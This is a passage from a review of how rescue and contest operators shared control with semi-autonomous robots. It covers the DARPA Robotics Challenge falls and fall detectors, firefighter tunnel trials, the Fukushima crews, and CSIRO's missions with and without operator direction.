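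Norton, Ober and colleagues observed the control rooms of 20 of the 23 teams for *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017). They compared how each team controlled its robot with the number of attempts at each task, the time taken and the critical incidents. Teams tended to perform better when they balanced the work between operator and robot and used several displays that combined sensor data in different frames of reference. For example, an operator might use the view from the robot's head to aim its hand and an outside view to check its elbow. The emphasis had moved from adding automation to improving the fit between the automation and the operator.

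Norton and colleagues write that these features "positively impacted" performance, but correlations between teams cannot establish that. The three top teams had been in the contest from the start and employed full-time professional staff, who could have produced both a better interface and a better robot. The causation may also be reversed, because a team whose robot walks reliably can automate more and needs fewer people to watch it. The robots differed too, and two of the top three moved mainly on wheels or tracks.

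Chance also had a large effect on the results. DARPA's organisers acknowledge that two runs per team were too few for a firm ranking and that ten or more would have been better. With only twenty teams, it is also hard to separate the effects of many features that tend to occur together. To find out whether combined displays help, an experimenter would need to test the same trained operators on the same robot, with and without the displays.

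### Operator errors and the checks that caught them

After the Finals, Atkeson and colleagues, whose own team, WPI-CMU, came seventh, asked the teams to volunteer reports of what had gone wrong. Each of the top six teams had made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The paper gives no count of the falls or points lost to these errors, and teams may have left embarrassing details out of their reports.

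They also wanted to settle a disagreement about the effects of speed. Tartan Rescue's operators had tried to go as fast as possible, and their robot fell even though its designers had thought it too stable to fall. WPI-CMU had tried to score points regardless of time, and its two-legged robot never fell. They found no sign in the reports that any robot fell because it moved too fast. Hurrying seems to have affected the operators instead. This fits the errors at the top of the table, but the effect is hard to separate from other differences between teams.

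Many failures had other causes. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground height was off by 4 centimetres. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had software bugs that long testing on copies of the course had not revealed.

IHMC's robot fell twice in its first run. The team's engineers, Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, analysed both falls in their chapter of the book by Spenko and colleagues. On the rubble, the operator commanded a step the robot could not make, and other people watching had agreed with it. The team had practised on more difficult terrain and become overconfident. The software could warn of steps out of reach, but the warning was reliable only on flat ground. An earlier version had blocked risky steps, but the operators had switched it off because it also blocked steps they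 thought were safe.

The checks worked on the stairs. A red bar over the camera image showed that the robot's foot was not properly on the step, and the robot was visibly wobbling. With the hour nearly over, the team ignored both signs and commanded another step, and the robot fell. Atkeson and colleagues add that an undetected software bug helped cause the fall, so the operators' decision may not fully explain it. The next day the operator saw the same misalignment, repeated the step until the bar lined up, and got the robot to the top.

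Checks that acted by themselves were harder to ignore. IHMC's software monitored the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to step to come to rest. In the usual simplified model it is

ξ = x + v√(h/g)

Here x is the position of the robot's centre of mass along the ground, v is its speed, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the capture point was more than 4 centimetres from its intended position, the software stopped the arms and briefly ignored new arm commands. For a centre of mass one metre up, an unplanned sway of about 13 centimetres a second reaches that limit, even before the body has moved noticeably out of place. Johnson and colleagues credit this check with preventing a few falls, mostly after a hand had hit something. The operator also heard a beep that quickened as the error grew.

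WPI-CMU's fall detector included an estimate of outside forces, which matter when a robot leans on a drill. In one run, the robot nearly pushed itself over while cutting the wall. The software froze it, and the operator manually moved it back to safety. When the team replayed the recording, they found that tracking the centre of mass would have given a warning too late, and tracking the pressure under the feet gave too many false alarms. This comparison is based on a single near-fall, but the team says that the detector saved the robot several times in practice and in the contest. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe their general strategy as detecting a likely catastrophe, stopping, and letting the remote operator resolve the problem.

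Freezing the robot overrides the operator, as the Birmingham software did, but the robot does not then follow a plan of its own. The operator loses a second or two and decides what happens next. Freezing works when the robot is standing on two feet but would not work in the middle of a stride, so during walking IHMC's software put the swinging foot down sooner instead. It did this on seven steps of the second run, when the robot was already damaged from its falls.

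Some teams had not prepared enough for losing contact with the operator. As Atkeson and colleagues understand it, Tartan Rescue's robot lost its connection while driving, when the connection should have been good, and crashed the vehicle. They point out that the robot could easily have stopped by itself. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs and had not programmed it to do anything in the meantime.

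### Designing for a person who can observe, predict and direct

Johnson and colleagues had built their system using a method they call coactive design, which is based on the idea that people usually stay involved in a job after giving it to a robot. An operator who no longer places the robot's feet still has to notice when the software places one badly. The operator therefore needs to observe what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when the plan is wrong. The robot needs corresponding information from the operator.

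The team drew up a table for each task. It listed the steps, what each step required, and whether the person or the robot could do it alone, do it unreliably, or help the other do it. For crossing rubble, the table showed that software could usually match a footstep to the height and slope of the ground but could not yet keep it away from edges. The engineers then added how often each step succeeded in practice and how long it took. Adjusting footsteps took 44% of the time on rubble and swinging the legs took 31%, so making the legs faster was not the first priority.

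The table also showed several ways to reach the same result. The operator could accept the software's footsteps, place every one by hand, or let the software propose them and move the doubtful ones. If one way failed, the operator could use another. For the same reason, the team moved away from fixed scripts. For cutting the wall, they built a tool that let the operator change the angle of approach, the starting point and the shape of the cut just before the robot began. Johnson and colleagues admit that this is less autonomous than a script, but a script fails when the wall is not where its author expected.

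The driving display shows that even a simple aid can help an operator. A robot arm turned the steering wheel but lagged behind the operator's commands. One line on the screen showed where the vehicle would go at the steering angle the operator had commanded, and another showed where it would go at the wheel's current angle. An operator who saw only the second line might have kept turning and oversteered.

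Atkeson and colleagues also blame interfaces for many errors, and they consider work on human-robot interaction the cheapest way to improve performance. They want the operator to have as few choices as possible, perhaps just a large green button to go and a much larger red one to stop. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that operators across the teams wanted to control the robot at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them. A screen could show only the two buttons while the plan is working and add the other controls when the operator rejects it. Even so, a green button would not have prevented IHMC's fall on the rubble, where the operator approved a bad step after being shown it.

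The evidence for coactive design comes mostly from IHMC's results. The team came first in the simulated round and second in both the Trials and the Finals. Johnson and colleagues counted 19 errors in the Finals that could have lost them second place, and argue that they did well because they could recover from their errors. They also cite a study of the Trials by Yanco and colleagues, which is more useful evidence because outsiders counted the critical incidents. IHMC had fewer than any other team observed.

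These results don't separate the effect of the design method from that of the team's other work. Johnson and colleagues name reliable walking as the other foundation of their approach, and in practice runs with three different operators, their robot crossed rubble harder than DARPA's 13 times out of 13. Seven teams in the contest used nearly the same hardware, the Atlas humanoid that DARPA supplied, and scored 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0, so software and operators clearly made a large difference. But the two teams with seven points, MIT and WPI-CMU, also let operators correct the robot's plans, and nobody ran the same Atlas with the previews and warnings switched off.

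## What firefighters and the Fukushima crews did with the autonomy they had

The leading teams at the Robotics Challenge employed full-time staff who had practised most of the tasks. Firefighters usually get much less time with a robot, and have no reason to use its autonomous functions unless they help. NIFTi, a four-year European Union project on robots for urban search and rescue (USAR), gave firefighters a robot that could do some of its own driving. *Usage of Autonomy Features in USAR Human-Robot Teams* (Larochelle, Kruijff and van Diggelen, 2013) reports that on 40-minute reconnaissance missions at a firefighting training site, the operators drove by hand three times as much as with any level of autonomy.

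### Five metres into the tunnel

The project started with plain teleoperation. In January 2011, three firefighters at the Dortmund fire brigade's training centre drove a wheeled robot around a mock tunnel accident. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues report in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue* that the firefighters spent about half their time navigating and that two of the three 15-minute runs ended early. The researchers expected a robot that drove itself to free the operator to look around, though the firefighters were already keeping track of the scene quite well. On the maps they sketched, most objects were within a metre of their true position.

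By December 2011 the project had a tracked robot with flippers. The operator could send it to a waypoint or landmark, give small spoken commands such as "go left", or steer by hand. A person listened to the spoken commands in place of speech-recognition software, so poor recognition cannot explain the results.

The test took place in a real tunnel in Italy. The search area was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, with wrecked vehicles, barrels, pallets, debris and smoke. The firefighter driving the robot sat in a command post with a mission commander, while a third person flew a small drone at the site.

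Every operator began with a high level of autonomy, but all of them took back control after about five metres, where the route became more difficult and many more objects came into view. Kruijff and colleagues give two kinds of explanation: the autonomous driving was slow and sometimes failed, and the operators did not understand or trust it. Too often the robot stopped partway through an action with no explanation to the operator.

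Larochelle and colleagues likewise identify reliability, trust and transparency as the things to improve. Transparency here means the operator can tell what the robot is doing, why, and whether it has succeeded. The three are hard to separate because an operator who sees a robot standing still can't tell whether it is doing a long calculation or has failed.

### Less effort, but mostly unused

*Measuring User Behavior in a Complex USAR Team Evaluation* (Smets, Neerincx and Looije, 2012) appears to describe the same trial in more detail. Six firefighters, with an average age of 42, completed it. Three could only steer by hand, using a compass rose on the screen. The other three could also use speech and waypoints. An observer recorded how long each person used each method, and the researchers scaled these durations to between 0 and 1.

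| Firefighter | By hand | Speech | Waypoints | Collisions counted by observer | Collisions reported by operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.82 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | – | – | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 19 | "Many" |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.08 | 17 | 4 |

In total, the three firefighters who had a choice steered by hand for 3.6 times as long as they used speech and waypoints, which is close to Larochelle and colleagues' ratio. But firefighter 4 used speech and waypoints slightly more than manual steering, while the other two steered by hand about nine times as long. When firefighter 4 wasn't steering by hand, almost all of the control was by speech rather than waypoints, and a spoken command like "go left" leaves the robot little to decide.

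The firefighters also rated the effort of each activity from 1 to 5. Steering by hand averaged 3.3 and waypoint driving 2.0, so they probably didn't avoid waypoints because setting them was too much work. The rating may understate the effort of waypoint driving, though, since operators probably used it most on the easy stretch at the start.

Firefighters 5 and 6, who had the autonomous functions but mostly steered by hand, hit things far more often than firefighter 4. Manual steering alone doesn't explain this, because the three firefighters who could only steer by hand had between 5 and 10 collisions each. Firefighters 5 and 6 may have driven further or through tighter gaps.

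Without firefighter 5, who gave no number, the operators reported 13 collisions and the observer counted 45. Operators who miss most of their own collisions cannot reliably judge whether the robot would drive better than they do.

### What the designers changed afterwards

*Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response* (Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2014) describes the system the project later built. Software chose among five flipper settings for the operator. Later work in Prague, however, found that unreliable flipper automation can take nearly as much effort as it saves. A new planner let operators change the level of autonomy at any time. They could suspend the robot's route to look at something or get out of a difficult spot, and skip or add tasks. The designers also required the robot to explain its behaviour clearly.

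In the project's fourth year, 18 people evaluated a display on which one team member could request information from the others. Some could not tell who was supposed to answer, so the designers proposed a version that named the responsible person. The project also developed software that estimated how busy each person was and could suggest a suitable level of autonomy.

It is unclear whether firefighters used autonomy more as a result, though the project's real deployment provides some evidence. After the first pilot, the head of the Dortmund fire brigade told a newspaper that such robots would play no role in disaster response in his lifetime. In June 2012, after two earthquakes in northern Italy, the Italian fire service asked the project to help assess damaged historic buildings.

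The team spent four days in the town of Mirandola in late July and explored a church and a cathedral. They took only part of their system, concentrating on robust robot control, video and three-dimensional mapping. They fitted the ground robot with a short mast carrying a movable camera, which showed the robot from behind and above, and found it very useful for teleoperation in tight spaces. Local rescuers were sceptical until they realised what information the robots could provide.

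Both robot operators were mentally overloaded in Mirandola, but the ground robot's driver could rest while it stood still and the team looked at the pictures. Kruijff and colleagues thought that better automatic hovering and turning on the spot would have helped the drone's operator, who had to attend to it constantly. Operators of ground robots need such help less because they can park the robot.

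A follow-up project, TRADR, aimed to make robots teammates that carried knowledge over from one sortie to the next (de Greeff, Hindriks and colleagues, *Human-Robot Teamwork in USAR Environments*, 2015). In 2018, the project was still working on the gap between what operators expect of a robot and what it does, and published *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming* (Kruijff-Korbayova, Racioppa and colleagues).

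### Cables and cameras at Fukushima

The crews at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had fewer choices. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the plant on 11 March 2011, nine months before the tunnel trial. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency owned robots designed for nuclear emergencies, but Kawatsuma (2017) reports that they were not ready. Nobody had maintained the robots in storage because money was short, and there were no trained operators. The agency had abandoned another robot.

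The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used machines it could get quickly, including the American PackBot and the 222-kilogram Warrior, which vacuumed and cleared obstacles in one reactor building. For harder-to-reach places, it used Quince, a Japanese tracked robot with flippers. In two months, engineers replaced Quince's radio link with a cable, improved its stair climbing, added cameras and sensors, and made it easier to operate and more reliable (TEPCO, 2016). TEPCO's list of these changes does not mention autonomous driving.

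Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues, the team behind Quince, describe their work in *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants*. One of the robot's jobs was to install a water gauge in a flooded basement. They write that TEPCO's future operators trained in a laboratory while the team fitted the equipment for that job. The robot reached the plant on 20 June.

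Experience on site led to two further changes: automatic cable winding and a backup radio link. At the World Trade Center, a second person had managed the cable by hand. Automatic winding takes over a tedious job and never steers the robot against the operator's wishes, so operators have little reason to refuse it.

IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* describes dozens of posts by an anonymous lead robot operator. The operators had to approach areas of high radiation to deploy the robots. According to a summary by The Kurzweil Library (2011), they worked the controls in five pairs of gloves and looked at the screen from behind bulky masks. The blogger wanted robots compact enough to turn on stair landings. A robot that needed fewer joystick movements would have suited operators wearing so many gloves, but only if its autonomous functions did not require fiddly work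 on a screen.

Later reviews also emphasise practical support for a human driver. Asama (2024), a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, recommends training and better interfaces to prevent operating errors, and combining cable and radio to prevent lost connections. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* lists organisation, the operation scheme and system integration as the major lessons.

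Some evidence suggests that people at Fukushima also resisted autonomy. Kruijff and colleagues cite a personal communication from Satoshi Tadokoro, one of Quince's developers, when they argue that autonomy is useless if the humans in the team don't accept it. They do not say which functions the crews turned down or why. Okada and Nagatani, who both worked on Quince, had already been developing automatic flipper control in the laboratory. But it is hard to count Fukushima as a case of operators rejecting useful help without knowing which autonomous functions the crews had on their robots and tried, since much of the time they may have had none.

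### How responders drive their robots now

In recent tests and deployments, a person still steers the robot much of the time. In New Jersey in August 2025, responders from six US states tried out three commercial robots, the tracked PackBot 525 and the four-legged Spot and Vision 60. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Inside look* describes them steering the robots around a mock chemical spill with handheld controllers. They also searched a rubble pile and sent the robots up stairs in an office building to find people playing victims.

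In the office building, the responders combined remote operation with "semi-autonomous functions". The article does not name these functions, so it is unclear whether responders used obstacle avoidance, a stair mode or automatic return when the radio link failed. They had asked for robots that could climb and descend a staircase with a turn in it, but that ability depends on the robot's body as much as its software.

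The organisers had surveyed 22 products before they chose the three, and the responders judged each robot on 20 criteria, according to PNNL's *Assessing Equipment for First Responders* (2026). Teledyne FLIR Defense, which makes the PackBot, reports in *PackBot is Top Dog in DHS SAVER Study* that its robot got the highest overall score. Autonomous functionality was one of the criteria, but the company says the arm, the picture quality and the ability to move in tight spaces were what exceeded operators' expectations. Because the overall score combines 20 criteria for three very different robots, it is weak evidence of how much anyone valued the autonomy.

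The manufacturer also says that a second PackBot freed one that had overturned in the rubble, whereas people had to go in and fetch other makers' robots when they got stuck. In a real emergency, a driving mistake could therefore put a person in the place the robot was meant to keep them out of. This gives crews a good reason to be cautious about who drives, although their own mistakes carry this risk as well as the software's.

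The software that places the legged robots' feet is always on, so operators never have to decide whether to use it. Counting how often they select an autonomous mode would miss this help.

Larger firefighting robots also depend on drivers. Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* contrasts an autonomous student design with the Los Angeles fire department's RS3, a 1.6-tonne tracked machine with a water cannon and a plough. A firefighter controls the RS3 from about 270 metres away, using four cameras. Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) reports that engineers are redesigning the Wolf R1, a firefighting robot first built for remote operation, to be fully autonomous.

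NIST, the US standards institute, notes that many public safety organisations already have robots but have struggled to deploy them effectively. A crew that wants assistance may also be unable to use it, as happened at the German chemical plant in 2024.

### Misplaced distrust or sound judgement

Operators who leave autonomy unused may be refusing useful help, or they may be judging correctly that it is too unreliable where they work. The tunnel trial contains evidence for both.

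The firefighters all tried autonomy before giving it up, so they were not simply prejudiced against it. They took over where the driving got harder, and the robot had been failing. *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, a University of Nottingham thesis, suggests that autonomy may help only when a robot is more reliable than any that existed at the time. In its trials, only a semi-autonomous robot with an average reliability of 97% significantly improved the team's performance and shortened the search compared with manual operation.

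However, the firefighters rated waypoints as less effort than steering, and because they noticed fewer than a third of their own collisions, they probably thought they were driving better than they were. An operator who remembers every failure of the robot but overlooks most of their own collisions will tend to take over too often.

A simple calculation shows why explanations matter as well as reliability. Suppose that steering one stretch by hand takes m seconds of attention and setting a waypoint takes a seconds. If the robot fails, the operator spends r seconds working out what happened and then drives the stretch by hand anyway. Handing over saves attention on average only if the robot's success rate is greater than

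(a + r) / (m + r)

With m = 30, a = 5 and r = 60 seconds, the robot has to succeed more than 72% of the time to save the operator attention. If it immediately reports what stopped it, reducing r to 15 seconds, a success rate above 44% is enough. But if the operator feels obliged to watch the robot the whole time, its autonomy saves no attention at any success rate. These numbers are invented and leave out the consequences of a crash, but they show that two operators could reasonably make opposite choices about the same robot, depending on how well they understood its failures.

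The firefighters may have done some of the manual driving to get a better view, rather than because they distrusted the robot. They took over when there was more to look at. The designers had partly anticipated this. When told to go to a car, the robot was supposed to pick a spot from which it could look through the window, as firefighters do. But an operator who glimpses something under a seat wants to move half a metre immediately, and steering is the quickest way. The Birmingham participants who stopped to read hazard signs had the same need.

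A better experiment could separate these explanations. Kruijff and colleagues planned to extend their use of a hidden person in place of software to compare the effects of technical failures and poor transparency. The hidden driver could steer the robot almost perfectly while the firefighters believed it was driving itself. If the firefighters still took over after five metres, unreliability could not be the reason. In other runs, the driver could fail on purpose, with and without an explanation on the screen. Removing everything worth inspecting from some stretches would show how often people took over just to look.

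The experimenters would also need to know what the real software would have done after each takeover. They could later put the robot back at the same spot and let it continue by itself several times, since one success might be luck. *RoboCupRescue Rules 2025F* (RoboCupRescue Robot League, 2025) uses repeated trials to measure reliability in robot contests. The takeover was justified if the robot usually got stuck, but the firefighter gave up useful help if it usually got through safely.

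Operators can't learn in one afternoon when to rely on a new robot. Because emergency organisations are often sceptical of autonomous functions, Chiou and colleagues recommend introducing them gradually, with a person still able to drive. Experienced operators came to trust autonomy in search missions run by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Researchers would have to follow the same crew over several exercises to find out whether firefighters would too, and whether their trust was well placed. A crew that was learning to judge its robot would hand over more of the stretches the robot handles well and keep driving those where it fails.

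## The CSIRO search missions with and without an operator's direction

Expert operators at CSIRO left nearly all the driving to their robots and told them which parts of a site to search, whereas the firefighters in the tunnel trial mostly drove by hand. Researchers compared these CSIRO missions with others in which the operator could not direct the robots. The robots found more objects when the operator could direct them, but most of the difference came from a single pair of missions.

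### One supervisor for a team of robots

CSIRO's team built its system for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, where the Czech and Canadian team used its automatic flippers. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, eight teams sent robots through tunnels, caves and a mock subway station. They had an hour to find 40 objects, including backpacks, drills and heated mannequins that represented survivors. Teams scored a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. Only one person could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course, a rule that *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes as characteristic of the contest.

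The operator could easily have too much to do. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes another team's software assistant, which guided the operator through a long list of small tasks. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* that the CSIRO team changed its approach from one round to the next. In the first round, the supervisor placed waypoints by hand. In the second, the robots explored with no option for human input. By the final, the supervisor could drive a robot with a joystick, send it to a waypoint, let it explore freely or use directed autonomy. The team tied for the top score with 23 points and lost first place on a tie-breaker.

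### How the robots share out the search

Each CSIRO ground robot maps the terrain it can drive on and exchanges maps with the others whenever they are in radio contact. Where known ground borders unknown ground, the software creates an exploration task. The robots then bid for the tasks, and the highest bid wins. A task is worth less to a robot the longer the robot would take to complete it:

value = c · λ^τ

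Here c is the reward for the task, τ is the time until the robot would finish it, and λ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose λ is 0.99 per second and every reward is 1. For a robot that could finish a side room in 20 seconds and a tunnel in 60, the room is worth 0.82 and the tunnel 0.55, so the robot bids for the room. A second robot that could finish the tunnel in 30 seconds bids 0.74 for it and gets it.

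CSIRO gave every exploration task the same reward. Its engineers had tried giving higher rewards to tasks likely to reveal more space, but the robots then abandoned narrow tunnels for open areas.

The operator can add a task, assign one to a particular robot, cancel one or mark a priority region on the map. One kind of region affects only the tasks inside it, while another affects everything the robots can reach by going through it, so the operator can prioritise a passage beyond a junction without knowing where it leads. For example, if marking the tunnel doubled its reward, the first robot would value it at 1.09 and choose it over the side room. With these numbers, doubling a reward makes up for about 69 seconds of extra travel.

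The robots can keep bidding among themselves when they lose contact with the operator, which happened often underground. In each of the two half-hour preliminary rounds of the final, a four-legged Spot robot went out of radio range and fell on some train tracks. To prevent this from happening again in the prize run, the supervisor lowered the priority of the area leading to the tracks. While out of contact, the robot climbed the stairs to the subway platform, explored it and went down the stairs on the other side. It fell about 40 minutes into the run.

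Changing a priority is therefore a good way for operators to use what they have learned, but they can do it only while the radio works.

The supervisor's involvement also depended on how many robots were still working. One Spot spent 73% of the prize run on prioritised tasks and about 1% under joystick control. A tracked robot that outlasted the others spent 54% of the run driving to waypoints and 17% under joystick control. Near the end, the supervisor drove this robot towards the fallen robots to collect their data, and the last successful report arrived with 25 seconds left.

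### Twelve missions, with and without direction

Robinson and colleagues first reviewed four hour-long runs by the CSIRO team in natural caves. The operator had used the joystick less than 4% of the time, and every run had scored four points, which suggested that the robots might manage alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* tested this in a controlled experiment of twelve 30-minute missions at CSIRO's site in Brisbane.

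The course included ramps, rocks, stairs, a tunnel and narrow gaps between barriers. The researchers changed its layout on each of the three days and hid 16 objects in it. Each mission used two tracked robots and one Spot, except for one pair of missions that used two Spots.

Two operators took part, each with about 100 hours' experience of the system. On each course, an operator first ran a mission with every control available. In a second mission on the same course, the operator sent the robots to a common starting point and then could not direct them. The researchers' published logs give these scores:

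| Course and operator | Objects found with direction | Objects found without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give a total of 81 objects for the missions without direction, which seems to include two reported after time ran out. On either count, operators and robots together found more. But seven of the 11 extra finds in the table come from operator 1's pair of missions on the second course. Without that pair, the totals are 76 out of 80 with direction and 72 out of 80 without it.

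Three of the six pairs were ties, and in the other three the mission with an operator's direction did better. If direction made no difference, three untied pairs would all have the same type of mission doing better a quarter of the time. The result is encouraging but does not establish how much an operator adds on a typical course.

The robots also covered about 11% more ground when an operator directed them, 17,714 square metres compared with 15,937. They made their first find sooner too, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds.

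Safety staff followed the robots on foot and could stop them in an emergency. The researchers counted two safety stops with an operator's direction and three without. With direction, one robot tried to climb a steep ramp and another fell into a ditch. Without it, one robot caught on some equipment, one fell and one pulled at temporary fencing. Each condition had 19 robots running for half an hour, so a difference of one event is no evidence that direction made the robots safer.

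### A person still checked the finds

The missions without direction were not fully autonomous, because the operator still checked the robots' finds before submitting them. This check was essential because CSIRO's object detector produced many false alarms. In the prize run of the Subterranean Challenge, the robots sent 203 reports, of which 29 were correct, and the rules allowed each team 45 submissions. If the operator had submitted 45 reports at random, only about six would have been correct.

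When operators could direct the robots, they could also correct a report that gave the wrong type or position for an object, whereas without direction they could only confirm reports that were already right. One operator said that a point in the first mission had depended on such a correction. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from better reporting rather than from where the robots went. The researchers could have separated these effects by letting the operator correct reports in every mission and withholding only the controls for the robots.

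### Finds that waited for the operator

In the missions with direction, the robots spent 70% of the time in directed autonomy and 12% exploring without any input. Operators rarely drove with the joystick, though the paper gives two different figures for how much they did. The first, 7.6% of mission time, is given with an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission, so it seems to count the operator's time. The second, 1.25%, is in a breakdown of the robots' modes and seems to count their combined time. An operator can drive only one robot at once, so with three or four robots the second figure should be much lower. This explains most of the difference, but two minutes would still be about 2% of the robots' combined time.

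The two operators still found the missions harder work when they could intervene, rating mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher on the NASA-TLX. Ratings from two people may not apply to other operators, but the direction of the result is plausible because an operator without controls has only pictures to check. One of the two described the missions without direction as less stressful but more frustrating, because he wanted to jump in and help.

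Directing the robots also made operators slower to check finds. With direction, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to start looking at a find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds without it. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit the find, compared with 31 seconds.

The delay could matter greatly to a survivor. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the picture until almost 11 minutes into the mission and submitted it nearly three minutes later. In the matching mission without direction, a robot took 4 minutes 19 seconds to detect the same mannequin, but the operator reported it six minutes earlier than in the first mission.

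Although this was the most extreme case, the logs show a similar pattern across all six pairs. With direction, the robots detected the mannequin about 55 seconds sooner on average, but operators first looked at its picture 17 seconds later (6 minutes 13 seconds into the mission, compared with 5 minutes 56 seconds without direction).

The fixed order of the missions makes these delays hard to interpret. By the second mission of a pair, the operator had already seen most of the objects and knew roughly where they were, which should have made the pictures quicker to check. The researchers also point out that nobody had told the operators to review finds as fast as possible. A fairer test would have varied the order or had each operator run the second mission on an unfamiliar course.

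A rescue team could also give the checking to a second person. Robinson and colleagues suggest testing several operators with a shared pool of robots. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) has since reported such a test, with 18 pairs of people and three robots. The system lets only one operator control each robot at a time, to prevent conflicting commands. Pairs coordinated better when they worked around the same virtual map in one place than when each person had a separate map. The experiment had no condition in which the robots searched alone, so it does not show whether a second operator is worth having.

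### Why the operators stepped in

In interviews after each mission, operators most often said they had intervened to save time. A robot planned before it moved and slowed down near obstacles, whereas an operator with a good radio link could drive it at full speed. Operators also sent robots to areas the software had missed, and kept them out of a playground with large rocks where a Spot robot might catch a foot.

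In the mission with only seven finds, a robot got through a narrow gap behind a building but went no further because its software created no exploration task on the far side. The operator thought that a short drive with the joystick or a couple of waypoints would have been enough to get the robot exploring again. Much of the course lay beyond narrow places like this one, so a few seconds of intervention could have made a large difference.

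Operators also wanted to spread the robots out or send a second one after the first as a backup. Software can do some of this coordination. In *PA-SaR* (2026), a simulated search team had 92–94% fewer collisions between robots when a central supervisor assigned its tasks. The supervisor appears to be a program, so the result concerns coordination, not human judgement. CSIRO's robots already divided tasks among themselves in both conditions, so the operator had less coordination to improve.

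Operators had weaker reasons for some interventions. One said he felt more need to intervene on a day when trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood. Operators also said their guidance had probably been unnecessary in several missions. In the last pair of missions, the robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner without direction than with it.

Watching the robots work alone changed the operators' opinions of them. One had expected the robots' routes to make them run out of time, but they covered the ground quickly. Both operators said they would rely on the autonomy more in future, and one recommended showing such missions to new operators. Even after 100 hours with the system, the operators were still learning to predict it. The success they had just seen gave them some reason to trust the robots, but three days on one site is limited evidence for trusting them in a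 collapsed building.

### Robots that rolled when people took over

An operator told Robinson and colleagues that on an earlier cave run, the operators had not trusted the robots' autonomy and had taken manual control. The robots rolled over, and the falls damaged their hardware.

Kottege and colleagues describe what was probably the same event, a test in September 2020 that the team organised after the pandemic cancelled the contest's cave round. Tracked robots rolled over several times. Some rolled because the ground gave way, and others because of software faults that the team easily fixed. Most rolled when an operator tried to force them by joystick into places where the autonomous software would not drive them.

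The software had a three-dimensional map of the ground around the robot and could use it to estimate whether a slope was too steep. The operator saw a delayed camera picture and had less sense of how the robot was tilting. Kottege and colleagues concluded that the robots drove better on this terrain than a remote operator could.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the operators, because they took over on ground that the software had judged too dangerous. Staying out of a steep passage keeps a robot from rolling over there but leaves the passage unsearched. Whether an intervention was needless depends on what lay beyond the passage and how often a robot could have got through, and the team published no such figures. In a search without a known victim, however, seeing a little further is usually not worth breaking a robot, since the rest of the mission then has one robot fewer.

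Kottege and colleagues reached a different conclusion about choosing where to search. The software sometimes treated an unexplored narrow doorway as explored, or sent robots back to places they had already visited. Operators could easily correct these mistakes from the map. This is a good argument for directed autonomy, in which the operator can send a robot to a missed doorway without steering it over the rubble in front of it.

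As on the Idaho robot, the screen could also show why a robot will not go somewhere, for example by marking the slope that the software has classified as too steep. One operator in the Brisbane missions asked for a similar warning about areas that might be dangerous for a robot. The operator could still overrule the software, but would know the risk.

### Less experienced operators in four simulated tunnels

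The two operators in Brisbane were experts, and people who know the robots less well may choose worse interventions. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested this with 27 people in CSIRO's simulator. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics, and five had substantial experience.

Each person watched a tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a waypoint. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same movements until they intervened. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention and compared the area it explored with the area it covered when nobody intervened.

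The robot covered significantly more ground with help from experienced or intermediate users than it did alone. The difference was not significant with novices (p = 0.13), and some of their interventions reduced the area covered. Novices and intermediates sometimes sent the robot into a narrow tunnel where it would have trouble, or pointed it the wrong way when it arrived.

The researchers designed every tunnel to include a failure that a well-chosen waypoint could fix. This should have favoured human help, which makes the novices' result more striking. But in the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made good progress until late in the run, when it went back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of taking a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people noticed the mistake and corrected it.

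The experiment had only five experienced users. Its statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as coming from different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The robot working alone seems to have had just one run in each tunnel. The results therefore support Robinson and colleagues' finding that skilled direction can help, but show only roughly how much skill it takes.

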